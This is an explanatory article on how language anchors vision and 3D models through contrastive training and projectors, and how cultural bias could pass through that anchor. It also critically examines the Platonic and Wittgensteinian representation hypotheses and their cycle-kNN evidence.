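# Language as the Anchor for Vision and 3D Models, and the Cultural Bias It May Carry

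## What does it mean for language to anchor vision and 3D models?

Many AI systems that handle photographs or three-dimensional shapes learn about them through text. During training, developers pair a picture with its caption, or a digital model of a chair with the word "chair", and adjust the system until its internal descriptions of the two match. Language is then the anchor, the reference to which developers fit the other kinds of data. In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that even separately trained models drift towards the structure of language. Their broader impact statement lists a benefit, that engineers could use language as "a natural alignment anchor" and reduce the computation needed. They also warn that language "inherently carries cultural biases", and that future systems which over-rely on it "may inherit and amplify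 these biases". They add that they are describing a structural tendency in current training, which doesn't show that language is the correct or complete representation of reality.

The warning involves three separate questions. The first is whether vision and 3D models lean towards language at all. The second is whether bias passes from text into those models, which could happen through captions alone, even without a natural lean towards language. The third is whether language represents the world better than pictures or shapes do, which even a strong lean would not establish.

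### Embeddings and similarity

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or 3D shapes. A common way to store a 3D shape is as a point cloud, a set of points in space sampled from the object's surface. An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers, and that list is the input's embedding. A list of 512 numbers picks out a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so two embeddings can lie near each other or far apart. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

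$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Lists that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), score 1. Lists at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), score 0, and lists that point in opposite directions score −1.

An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. If developers train the two encoders separately, a given position in an image embedding has no relation to the same position in a text embedding. The cosine similarity between a photograph and its caption is then meaningless, even if their embeddings have the same length. Contrastive training aligns the two embedding spaces by pulling the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushing those of mismatched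 pairs apart.

### How CLIP learned from captions

The best-known case is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Later systems adopted its training method and often its encoders. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. The list of terms began with every word that occurred at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

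One training step begins with a batch of N pairs. For CLIP, N was 32,768. The image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers and the text encoder does the same for each caption. A learned matrix on each side then maps these lists into a shared space, and the program scales every embedding to length one, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. Next it fills a table with N rows and N columns, one cell for each possible combination of picture and caption. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal. All the other cells, about 1.07 billion of them at CLIP's batch size, are mismatches. Writing $u_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$ and $v_i$ for that of its caption, the contrastive loss is

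$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of choosing the right picture for a given caption. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. In CLIP, $\tau$ started at 0.07, and training adjusted it.

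Suppose a batch holds three captions, and a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 and 0.10 with the others. At a temperature of 0.07, the right caption gets a probability of about 65%, and the picture's share of the loss is 0.44. If the similarity with the right caption increases to 0.40 while the others stay the same, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.12. The program calculates which small changes to the two encoders, the two matrices and the temperature would lower the total loss, makes them, and moves on to the next batch.

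Before adopting the contrastive method, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise standard image categories three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occurred, in no order. Replacing that simpler prediction task with the contrastive one made learning another four times as efficient, because the model only has to pick out the right caption as a whole, not reproduce it. But this also limits which visual details the image encoder learns to keep. A detail lowers the loss only if it helps to tell one caption from another, so training does not reward keeping details that people rarely mention and that do not go along with anything they do mention.

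Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into categories for which it had no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A user types the category names, the text encoder embeds them, and the program assigns each picture to the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

Language anchors CLIP only in the sense that the captions provide all its information about which pictures belong with which ideas. Neither of CLIP's encoders is a fixed reference, because both started from random values and changed during training. The systems built on top of CLIP do have a fixed reference.

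### Fitting a 3D encoder to a finished space

Labelled 3D data is scarce. ShapeNet55, one of the largest public collections when Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ULIP*, took up the problem, holds about 52,500 objects in 55 categories. Their answer was to borrow the knowledge in an image–text model. For each object they assembled a point cloud, a picture rendered from one of 30 viewpoints, and a text. The text came from the object's catalogue entry: they took a word from it, put the word into 64 sentence templates such as "a point cloud model of [WORD]", and averaged the 64 embeddings. The image and text encoders came from SLIP, a variant of CLIP, and stayed frozen, meaning that training left them unchanged. Only the point-cloud encoder learned. Its loss was a sum,

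$$L=L_{\text{shape,image}}+L_{\text{shape,text}}$$

where each term has the contrastive form given above. The researchers froze the older encoders because updating them on so few objects made them lose what they had learned before.

*OpenShape* (Liu, Shi et al., 2023) kept this arrangement and enlarged the data to 876,000 shapes. Most came from Objaverse, a collection of models uploaded by web users, often under names like "new project". The team used GPT-4, a language model, to remove the uninformative names, about 30% of the total. They added captions from two automatic captioning systems and the captions of similar-looking web images. A shape may therefore be fitted to text written by a machine, or to a stranger's description of something that only looks like it. The resulting encoder chose the right category out of 1,156 in 46.8% of cases, compared with less than 10% for earlier methods.

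Contrastive training pushes each shape in a batch away from the descriptions of the others, which is a problem when two of the shapes are apples. *OpenShape* reduced this problem by using the frozen image and text embeddings to find such look-alikes and leave them out of the comparison. The existing image–text space therefore also determines which shapes count as the same kind of thing. *CLIP-GS* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which encodes shapes stored as clouds of small coloured blobs, also uses captions to weight images. It takes five rendered views of each shape and gives less weight to those that match the caption poorly.

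In all of these systems, language influences the 3D encoder directly through the text target and indirectly through the image target, because the frozen image encoder learned from captions. Dropping the text term from the loss removes only the direct influence.

### Two vessels and one word

A tall drinking vessel without a handle and a low, wide one with a handle can both be captioned "cup". Because the caption is the same, the text encoder produces the same embedding, $t$, for both. If the loss contains only a text term, both shapes have the same target, and the best embedding for each shape is $t$ itself.

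Now suppose each shape also has an image target. The two vessels look different, so their pictures have different embeddings, $u_1$ and $u_2$. If we ignore the pushes from mismatched pairs and give the two pulls equal strength, the best embedding of length one for a vessel points along $t+u$, halfway between the word and the picture. With invented numbers in three dimensions, let $t=(1,0,0)$, $u_1=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and $u_2=(0.6,0,0.8)$. The two shapes end up at about (0.89, 0.45, 0) and (0.89, 0, 0.45), with a cosine similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.36 for the two pictures. The shapes remain distinct, but the shared word draws them much closer together than their pictures are.

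Real training would not make the two embeddings exactly equal even with text alone, because the encoder receives different geometry for each and never reaches the ideal solution. But a text-only loss does not reward keeping them apart. A more detailed caption, such as "a tall blue cup without a handle", would separate the vessels in text too, so short captions are at least as responsible for the missing detail as language itself.

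Xue and colleagues tested what each target contributes by training without it. They measured zero-shot classification on ModelNet40, a set of computer-made objects in 40 categories, and on a harder subset that excludes every category whose name, or a near-synonym of it, occurred in the training data. The figures below are for PointBERT, one of their encoders.

| Target during training | All 40 categories | Harder subset |
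|---|---|---|
| Text only | 44.7% | 14.7% |
| Image only | 35.5% | 34.1% |
| Text and image | 60.4% | 37.1% |

The text target helped most with category names the encoder had already been trained on. On unfamiliar categories, nearly all the benefit came from the image target. Liu and colleagues found something close to the opposite with their larger data. Dropping the text term cut accuracy on the 1,156 categories from 42.0% to 23.3%, while dropping the image term lowered it by only one point. They attribute this to the modality gap, in which CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy somewhat separate regions even after training, so a shape's embedding can be close to that of its picture but still some way from that of its name. Richer captions probably also explain part of the difference from *ULIP*, though no experiment isolates their effect.

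In both tests, the encoder has to pick a category name, so they measure closeness to words and not whether it can tell one cup from another. The nearest thing to evidence on that point is a demonstration by Xue and colleagues, who used photographs to search a set of point clouds. A picture of a fighter jet retrieved fighter-like shapes, and one of an airliner retrieved airliners. However, that encoder had both targets, and the demonstration covers only a handful of pictures.

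### Projecting images into a language model

To build a chatbot that can discuss pictures, engineers instead add vision to a language model, which takes in text as a sequence of embeddings, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). They run the picture through an image encoder, then through a small network called the projector, which converts the result into the same format as the token embeddings. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model of this design, uses CLIP's image encoder and a two-layer projector.

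The image features have to land somewhere the language model can use them, and the reason lies in attention, the operation by which these models combine information from different positions in a sequence:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each position supplies a query, a key and a value. The dot products of queries with keys determine how much of each value passes through. ($d$ is the number of components in each vector and is used to keep the products in a workable range.) *When Language Overwrites Vision* (Saini, Tang et al., 2026) points out that a dot product between something derived from a word and something derived from an image patch is informative only if both lie in the same coordinate system. This design therefore requires some alignment, and when the language model was trained first, the coordinate system is the one it learned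 from text.

*LangBridge* (2025) examined projectors after 100, 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and again after the final tuning. It found that they gradually learned to place image features close to the region spanned by the embeddings of the corresponding words. The paper also proposes a projector that does this explicitly, giving the language model every visual embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings in its vocabulary.

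*The Dominance of Text Space* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) turned the observation into a hypothesis, "Text Space as Anchor". Under this hypothesis, vision adapts to language, whereas many practitioners assume that each adapts to the other. The text space is rigid because the language model is frozen. It is also anisotropic, meaning that valid token embeddings crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions. Only the projector can change, so it must learn to place its output inside the cone. If later training on a special task moves that output outside, the language model receives inputs unlike its token embeddings, and the researchers suspect that this contributes to errors such as describing objects that are not there.

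They tested the projector of LLaVA-1.5, tuning it separately on eight image-recognition datasets that ranged from car models to satellite photographs. They subtracted the original weights from the tuned ones, split the result into components ordered by size, and added roughly the largest quarter back to the original projector. This gave an average accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 54.9% without tuning, 69.5% when they added back the whole difference, and 77.8% with ordinary tuning.

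These results only partly support the hypothesis. The projector constrained to the anchor did slightly worse on the visual tasks than the one tuned without constraint. Adding the whole difference back at full strength should restore the tuned projector, so the eight-point gap between 69.5% and 77.8% must come from some detail of the set-up. The filter also selects the largest changes in the weights, which need not be the changes that keep image features inside the cone. More basically, a frozen language model cannot adapt to vision, whatever its geometry. The one-way fit that Chen and colleagues describe is real, but it results from the engineers' decision to freeze the model, so it is not evidence that vision would move towards language if both were free to change.

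Experiments by Saini and colleagues illustrate how a text-shaped space can affect what a model reports seeing in a picture. They embedded a large set of captions and computed the directions along which those embeddings vary most. The leading directions were nearly identical across text collections, which suggests that they reflect general habits of language more than the content of particular captions. Image features inside the models lay heavily along the same directions. The team then selected photographs that showed a dining table but lacked things that usually appear with one, such as a person, a cup or a bottle. The unmodified model often reported the missing things anyway. When the researchers subtracted the leading text directions from the image features, these false reports fell by more than half on average.

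On a general captioning test the effect was smaller. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but the model also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell from 35.2% to 29.8% without a drop in real objects mentioned. When a model adds a cup to a caption because cups and tables often appear together in text, it shows that patterns of wording can override what is in the picture. The 2026 warning depends on this sort of mechanism, although the cup example itself has virtually no cultural content.

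Some systems rely on language even more. *TextME* (2026) uses a language model's embedding space as the single anchor for several modalities, and *Text-centric Alignment for Bridging Test-time Unseen Modality* (Tsai, Yen and colleagues, 2025) converts every input into written text before further processing. Anchoring to language is a design choice, and *Inverse-LLaVA* (2025) instead maps text into the vision space.

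### Why language became the default

Captions were easy to collect because the internet offered hundreds of millions of pictures with some text already attached. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, the carefully labelled image collections of the time, had only about 100,000 training photographs each, and every label took human work. Fixed lists of labels were also narrow. Radford and colleagues mention two large earlier projects that limited themselves to 1,000 and 18,291 categories, whereas a sentence can describe nearly anything its writer has words for.

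Language also suits users, who search for pictures and give instructions in words. A model whose image embeddings already share a space with text embeddings can respond to them without further training. Radford and colleagues saw this as an advantage over methods that learn from images alone, which produce a representation but do not connect it to language.

Language models were also already strong when engineers began attaching image encoders to them. Training a small projector takes far less computation than training a new system to reason about pictures from scratch. Fitting a 3D encoder to a frozen space takes little computation for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues computed all their text and image embeddings once, stored them, and trained on a single graphics processor for about 300 hours. Because of these savings, many later systems share a few anchors, and a flaw in one anchor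 can pass to every system fitted to it.

### What counts as a bias

A social bias is a systematic association of a social group with traits, roles or value that the task does not justify. For example, an image search for "doctor" might rank men above women who wear the same coat in the same kind of ward. A cultural bias is a systematic preference for the categories, objects or interpretations of some cultures over others. The two vessels show how a cultural bias could arise even if the data contains no insults or stereotypes. If another language has separate everyday words for them, captions in that language supply two targets where English captions supply one, and a model anchored in English learns the English way of dividing things up.

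Bias propagation occurs when a bias passes from data, or from one component of a system, into another component or the outputs. A model can inherit a bias or amplify it. If 80% of the captions about nurses in a training set refer to women, a model that shows women for 80% of requests for "a nurse" has inherited the bias, and one that shows them for 98% has amplified it. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the text as well as the model.

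A difference between groups is not always a bias. An encoder that places pictures of beards nearer to "man" than to "woman" reflects a fact about faces, and a search for beards depends on it. Someone who asks for wedding clothes from Punjab and then from Sweden should get different pictures. But if a plain request for "a wedding" returns only white dresses, the system has treated one culture's custom as the general case. Whether that is a problem still depends on the task, since a bridal shop that sells only white dresses may want this result. To judge whether a gap in similarity scores between two groups is a bias, one also has to know what the system is for and what an even-handed answer would look like for that use.

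## Do models trained separately drift towards language?

CLIP and the 3D encoders fitted to it rely on language because engineers trained them to. The wider hypothesis concerns models trained separately, such as one network trained only on pictures and another trained only on text. The numbers in their embeddings do not correspond, so researchers instead compare which items each model places close together. Suppose a picture of a cup is nearest to pictures of a saucer and a teapot, and the cup's caption is nearest to the captions for the same saucer and teapot. The two models then represent the cup in a similar way.

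### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and tasks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Language has no special place in this account, because pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either recovers that world's structure.

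Their main measure, mutual kNN, counts shared nearest neighbours. For each of $N$ picture–caption pairs, it takes the $k$ nearest pictures and the $k$ nearest captions and calculates how far the two lists overlap:

$$\text{mutual kNN}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here $S_X(i)$ is the list of item $i$'s neighbours in one model and $S_Y(i)$ is the list in the other. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and set $k$ to 10, so two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. Stronger models of either kind, language or vision, agreed more with models of the other kind. But the highest score was 0.16, which means fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

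They give several reasons to expect convergence. A network that has to solve many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from than one that solves a single task, and a larger network is more likely to find the best of them. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. For an idealised world they add a mathematical argument based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would produce:

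$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If cups appear in 10% of scenes, saucers in 5% and both together in 4%, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of cup and saucer is log(0.04/0.005), or about 2.1. Some forms of contrastive training push the dot product of two embeddings towards their PMI, up to a constant. Counting words in perfect captions of these scenes would give the same PMI, so a vision model and a language model trained separately in this way would learn the same similarities.

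The argument holds only if every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Two different vessels that share the caption "cup" break this condition. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the information common to both modalities limits how well they can agree. They tested this by shortening detailed captions in steps and found that the more detailed captions agreed better with the pictures.

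*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not a representation. The PMI argument partly answers this, because a table of similarities can match a table of PMI values, though only in the idealised world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations. Researchers can rule out pure chance by shuffling the captions and measuring alignment again, but this does not show whether the shared structure comes from the world or from habits common to photographers and caption writers.

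Based on the Platonic hypothesis, Huh and colleagues expect larger models to amplify the biases in their data less and reproduce them more accurately.

### The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis

Agreement between two models doesn't show which one moved towards the other, and researchers can describe it either way. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared three language models with three vision models in *Implications of the Convergence of Language and Vision Model Geometries* and wrote that the language models converge towards the vision models. Zhang and colleagues propose the opposite. Their Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis treats language as an "attractor", meaning that sufficiently powerful models of every kind come to organise things the way language organises meanings. The name refers to Ludwig Wittgenstein's line "The limits of my language mean the limits of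 my world."

To find a direction, they needed a measure that can give different results depending on where it starts. Huh and colleagues had listed one, cycle-kNN, as the only non-symmetric measure among the eight they catalogued. It works as a round trip. To score "vision to language", the program starts with a picture and its caption and looks up the caption's ten nearest captions. It then takes the pictures that belong to those ten captions and looks up the ten nearest pictures of each. If the original picture turns up anywhere in these lists, the trip has succeeded. The score is the proportion of successful trips:

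$$\text{cycle-kNN}(X\to Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,i\in\bigcup_{j\in S_Y(i)}S_X(j)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not. The arrow is easy to misread, because a "vision to language" trip makes its first hop among captions and its return hop among pictures. The directional gap is the difference between the two scores:

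$$\Delta(X,Y)=\text{cycle-kNN}(X\to Y)-\text{cycle-kNN}(Y\to X)$$

Zhang and colleagues take a positive gap to mean that $Y$ has more coherent neighbourhoods than $X$, and therefore that $X$ is moving towards $Y$.

A trip has up to a hundred chances to return to its starting item, so cycle-kNN scores are much higher than mutual-kNN scores. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, about 9% of trips would succeed if neighbours were random.

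The study covered 58 models: 7 for point clouds, 22 for vision and 29 for language. For vision and language, the researchers used 1,024 picture–caption pairs from Wikipedia. For comparisons involving 3D, they used 1,024 objects from ShapeNet55, each with a point cloud, one rendered picture and a short text. They extracted embeddings from every layer of every model, computed the score for all combinations of layers, and kept the highest score in each direction. The main results, with $k$ set to 10, are these:

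| Pair of modalities (A and B) | A to B | B to A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 0.577 | 0.566 | +0.010 |
| Point clouds and language | 0.628 | 0.598 | +0.030 |
| Point clouds and vision | 0.720 | 0.674 | +0.046 |

The appendix gives different averages for the same seven point-cloud models. Its scores with language are 0.689 and 0.665 (a gap of 0.024), and its scores with vision are 0.795 and 0.754 (a gap of 0.041). The gaps have the same signs as in the main text, but the paper does not explain why the averages differ.

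The gap between vision and language is small. On average, about ten more of the 1,024 trips succeed in one direction than in the other. But the sign of the gap is fairly consistent. It is positive for 530 of the 638 pairs of vision and language models (83%). When Zhang and colleagues average each model's gap over its partners, the result is positive for all 22 vision models and 28 of the 29 language models. The 638 pairs are far from independent, because they reuse the same 51 models and the same 1,024 items.

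The researchers also measured how well models of the same modality agree. They used mutual kNN and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two complete tables of similarities and gives 1 for a perfect match. Average CKA was 0.904 among language models, 0.857 among vision models and 0.440 among point-cloud models. Mutual kNN gave the same order, with 0.562, 0.502 and 0.248. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that language models lie closest to the attractor. Similar training would explain the language models' high agreement equally well. All 29 learned by predicting the next token, and they include both original and fine-tuned versions of some networks, whereas the vision models had four different kinds of training. The researchers themselves attribute the low agreement among point-cloud models to the variety of methods in a young field.

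### A gap from six arbitrary points

To prove that cycle-kNN can be asymmetric, the paper's appendix places six items on two number lines, $X$ and $Y$, and uses two neighbours instead of ten.

| Item | Position in X | Position in Y | Nearest two in X | Nearest two in Y | X to Y succeeds | Y to X succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 34 | 2, 3 | 6, 2 | yes | no |
| 2 | 26 | 56 | 1, 3 | 4, 3 | yes | yes |
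| 3 | 49 | 58 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 60 | 57 | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 87 | 63 | 6, 4 | 3, 4 | yes | no |
| 6 | 90 | 37 | 5, 4 | 1, 2 | no | no |

For item 1, the trip from $X$ to $Y$ starts with its neighbours in $Y$, which are items 6 and 2. The neighbours of item 2 in $X$ include item 1, so the trip succeeds. The trip from $Y$ to $X$ starts with item 1's neighbours in $X$, which are items 2 and 3. Their neighbours in $Y$ are items 4, 3 and 2, which do not include item 1, so the trip fails. In total, five of the six trips succeed in one direction and three of the six in the other, a gap of one third.

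If $X$ were a vision model and $Y$ a language model, the example would count as vision moving towards language under the paper's rule, with a gap over thirty times the one in the real data. But nothing moved, because the positions are arbitrary and no network learned anything. Zhang and colleagues constructed the example only to show that an asymmetry is possible. Arbitrary numbers would favour either direction equally often, so a gap that keeps the same sign across hundreds of pairs must reflect some consistent difference between language embeddings and the rest. The example shows that this difference need not be a movement.

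It also exposes a disagreement within the paper. According to the main text, a high score comes from the space of the first hop, here $Y$. According to the appendix's comment on the example, it comes from the tight pairs in $X$, the space of the return hop. If the appendix were right, the same positive gap would point away from language.

### From a gap to a drift

Evidence for drift should compare models at different stages. Zhang and colleagues measured finished models, and they list tracking the gap during training as future work. The closest substitute in their data is comparing small models with large ones, since they hypothesize that models approach language as they become more powerful. The gap shows no such trend. It is 0.014 for the smallest vision model, with 5.7 million parameters, and 0.016 for the largest, with 7 billion.

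The scores themselves do not rise with model size either. From vision to language, the smallest model scores 0.639 and the largest 0.538. Zhang and colleagues present the flat gap as proof that the direction holds at every scale. It does show that the gap is not specific to large models, but a fixed difference between pictures and text would also produce a constant gap. Even the smallest model could already have finished drifting towards language, but then the data would contain no evidence of the drift.

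As a control, the researchers included six versions of CLIP, which did learn from captions, among the 22 vision models. If the gap measured how far a model has moved towards language, it should be distinctive in models trained to match text. It averages 0.004 for the three original CLIP models, compared with 0.012 for the sixteen vision models trained without captions. This helps Zhang and colleagues in one respect, because captions in the training data cannot be the cause of the gap. But it also means that we cannot use a model's gap to judge how close the model is to language.

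#### Noise and density

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to how densely the embeddings are packed. They measured the average distance between embeddings, after scaling each to length one, and found that language embeddings were among the most tightly packed at the layers where the modalities agree best. To test the link, they generated pairs of artificial datasets in eight shapes, such as clusters, rings and spirals, with 1,000 matched points each. They added up to five times as much noise to one dataset as to the other. The gap pointed towards the less noisy dataset and grew with the difference in noise.

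They count this as validation of the measure, and it does show that cycle-kNN detects such differences. But it also shows that a difference in noise is enough to produce a gap without any training. Real pictures and captions differ in a similar way. A photograph of a cup includes the light, the background and the camera angle, and any of these can affect which other photographs lie nearest. A caption leaves most of them out. Lists of neighbouring captions could therefore depend more on the subject, and less on incidental detail, than lists of neighbouring photographs do. This would favour trips whose first hop is among captions.

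Average distance, however, is a poor measure of this tidiness. Multiplying every distance by the same constant changes the average but leaves every list of neighbours, and therefore cycle-kNN, unchanged. The problem remains even when all embeddings have length one. For example, adding an extra coordinate with the value 3 to each embedding and scaling the results back to length one shrinks every distance by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The set looks much denser, but the order of the neighbours and every cycle-kNN score stay the same.

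For embeddings of length one, the average squared distance over all pairs, counting each item's zero distance to itself, is

$$2-2|m|^2$$

where $m$ is the average of all the embeddings. Apparent density is therefore largely a matter of how much all the embeddings in a model have in common. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) treat this common part as a bias of the individual model. They found that subtracting it and rescaling consistently made models agree more. Zhang and colleagues describe the rescaling but no subtraction, so their density figures may partly measure a quirk of each model instead of anything about meaning.

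The main results also contradict the density account. According to the appendix, the gap should be proportional to the difference in density, with language the densest, vision in the middle and point clouds the least dense. The gap between point clouds and language should therefore be the largest of the three, but in both versions of the results, the gap between point clouds and vision is larger. If gaps measured attraction, vision would attract 3D models more strongly than language does.

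#### The 3D texts and other details of the test

The text for each 3D object consists of the name of its category and a brief description of its shape. The 1,024 objects fall into 34 categories, about 30 to a category, so the ten nearest texts to a chair's are probably mostly those of other chairs. A 3D model that merely tells chairs from lamps will then complete many trips, and the direction of the gap may reflect how neatly people sorted the texts. (A later section returns to the weak alignment between text and 3D models trained without it.)

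Zhang and colleagues also tried a second asymmetric measure, a directional version of CKA. It agreed with cycle-kNN on the direction for vision and language, scoring 2.07 from vision to language and 0.63 the other way. But it gave the opposite direction from cycle-kNN for 3D and vision, scoring 17.4 from vision to point clouds and 5.6 the other way. The researchers treat directional CKA as a supplement because it is sensitive to the lengths of the embeddings and captures overall structure, whereas cycle-kNN captures local neighbourhoods. This is reasonable, but it leaves cycle-kNN as the only measure supporting the claim that the asymmetry runs in the same direction for all three pairs of modalities.

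An effect of about ten trips in 1,024 is small enough that details of procedure matter, and several are unclear. The paper proves that the gap must be zero when $k$ is 1 and every item has a single nearest neighbour, yet it reports a positive and statistically significant gap at $k=1$ for every pair of modalities. Duplicate texts might explain this for the 3D objects, since identical texts have no single nearest neighbour, but that explanation is less plausible for Wikipedia captions. One passage says that the researchers took a language model's embedding from the last token, and another says that they averaged over all tokens. The difference may matter, because Huh and colleagues found no strong alignment when they used the last token alone. The paper also reports a mutual-kNN score of 0.385 for vision and language, more than twice the highest score that Huh and colleagues reached with the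 same number of Wikipedia pairs, and does not discuss the difference.

Zhang and colleagues respond to doubts about robustness by pointing out that the gap stayed positive at every $k$ from 1 to 50 and that permutation tests, which compare the result with those from randomly rearranged data, were significant. These checks make it less likely that the gap is an accident of one setting. But a drift and a fixed difference in noise would both give the same sign at every setting, so these checks can't distinguish between them.

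### The information-bottleneck account

For a reason why models should approach language at all, Zhang and colleagues turn to the information bottleneck, a theory of efficient compression. It describes an ideal embedding $Z$ of an input $X$ for a task $Y$ as the one that minimises

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises all the information the embedding retains about the input, and the second rewards information that is useful for the task. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight each useful bit gets. Zhang and colleagues argue that strong compression favours discrete units that can be combined, and that language already has this form. They describe language as humanity's most optimised compression of what people perceive. A vision model that discards enough irrelevant detail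 would then arrive at a language-like structure.

For example, suppose there are eight equally likely pictures, four of cups and four of plates, the task is to tell cups from plates, and $\beta$ is 2. Lower scores are better. An embedding that identifies the exact picture retains 3 bits, of which 1 is useful, and scores $3-2=1$. An embedding with no information scores 0. An embedding that retains only the category scores $1-2=-1$, the best of the three, and is something like a word, since it is the same for every cup.

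If the task is instead to recognise each individual picture, the detailed embedding has 3 useful bits and scores $3-6=-3$, while the category embedding still scores $-1$. The formula now favours the detailed embedding, with the same $\beta$. The information that compression keeps therefore depends on the task, and the result resembles language only when the task needs the distinctions that words make. Several of the vision models in the study learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which requires texture and shape as well as the names of things.

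Zhang and colleagues call the account "an interpretive framework rather than a formal proof". They did not measure the quantities in the formula for any of their models, so the account shows at most that it would make sense for models to drift towards language under some conditions.

### Asymmetry between other kinds of models

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, had already found an asymmetry between text and pictures with a different measure. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each item's nearest neighbour in one model and finds its rank among the item's neighbours in the other:

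$$\text{imbalance}(X\to Y)=\frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r^{Y}_{i,\,j^*(i)}$$

Here $j^*(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of item $i$ in $X$, and $r^Y$ is its rank in $Y$. A score near 0 means neighbours in $X$ predict neighbours in $Y$ well, and a score near 1 means they predict nothing about $Y$.

They compared DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, using photographs with five human captions each. The imbalance was about 0.10 from text to pictures and 0.30 from pictures to text. In a set of 1,000 items, the picture belonging to the nearest caption would rank about 50th in closeness on average, and the caption belonging to the nearest picture about 150th. The difference runs in the same direction as in the results of Zhang and colleagues but is much larger. Llama 3.1, a smaller language model with 8 billion parameters, also showed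 a difference in this direction, so the size of DeepSeek-V3 does not fully explain it.

However, Acevedo and colleagues found similar asymmetries in comparisons where the idea of an attractor makes little sense. When DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller Llama model processed the same English sentences, the larger model's later layers predicted the smaller model's far better than the reverse. Within DeepSeek-V3, English sentences predicted their Italian, French, Spanish, German and Hungarian translations better than the translations predicted them, mostly in the last quarter of the network. A model's later layers also tended to predict its earlier layers better than the reverse.

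They illustrate the general point with the equation $y=x^2$. Knowing $x$ fixes $y$, but knowing that $y$ is 9 leaves open whether $x$ is 3 or −3. The relation is lopsided because squaring loses the sign, but neither variable moves towards the other. Similarly, a dataset predicts a noisy copy of itself better than the copy predicts the original.

This reading also fits the low gaps of the CLIP models in the study by Acevedo and colleagues. The two CLIP encoders predicted each other more evenly than DeepSeek-V3 and the vision models did, possibly because training pushed both towards the information they share. Acevedo and colleagues leave the cause of the text–picture asymmetry open, and name model size, training and the nature of the two modalities as candidates. Together with the cycle-kNN results, their study makes it fairly likely that embeddings of text and pictures differ in a consistent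 direction, but it does not support the further claim that picture embeddings are becoming more like those of text.

### How much do the models agree at all?

The case for a drift towards language also assumes that separately trained models are growing more alike, a claim that several groups re-examined in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that raw similarity scores favour large models for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. With measures such as CKA, even random embeddings look somewhat alike when they have many coordinates and the test has few items. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also favours deeper models, because they have more pairs and so more chances of a high score by luck.

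Their remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that pictures and captions no longer match, and repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and take as a threshold $c$ the score that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

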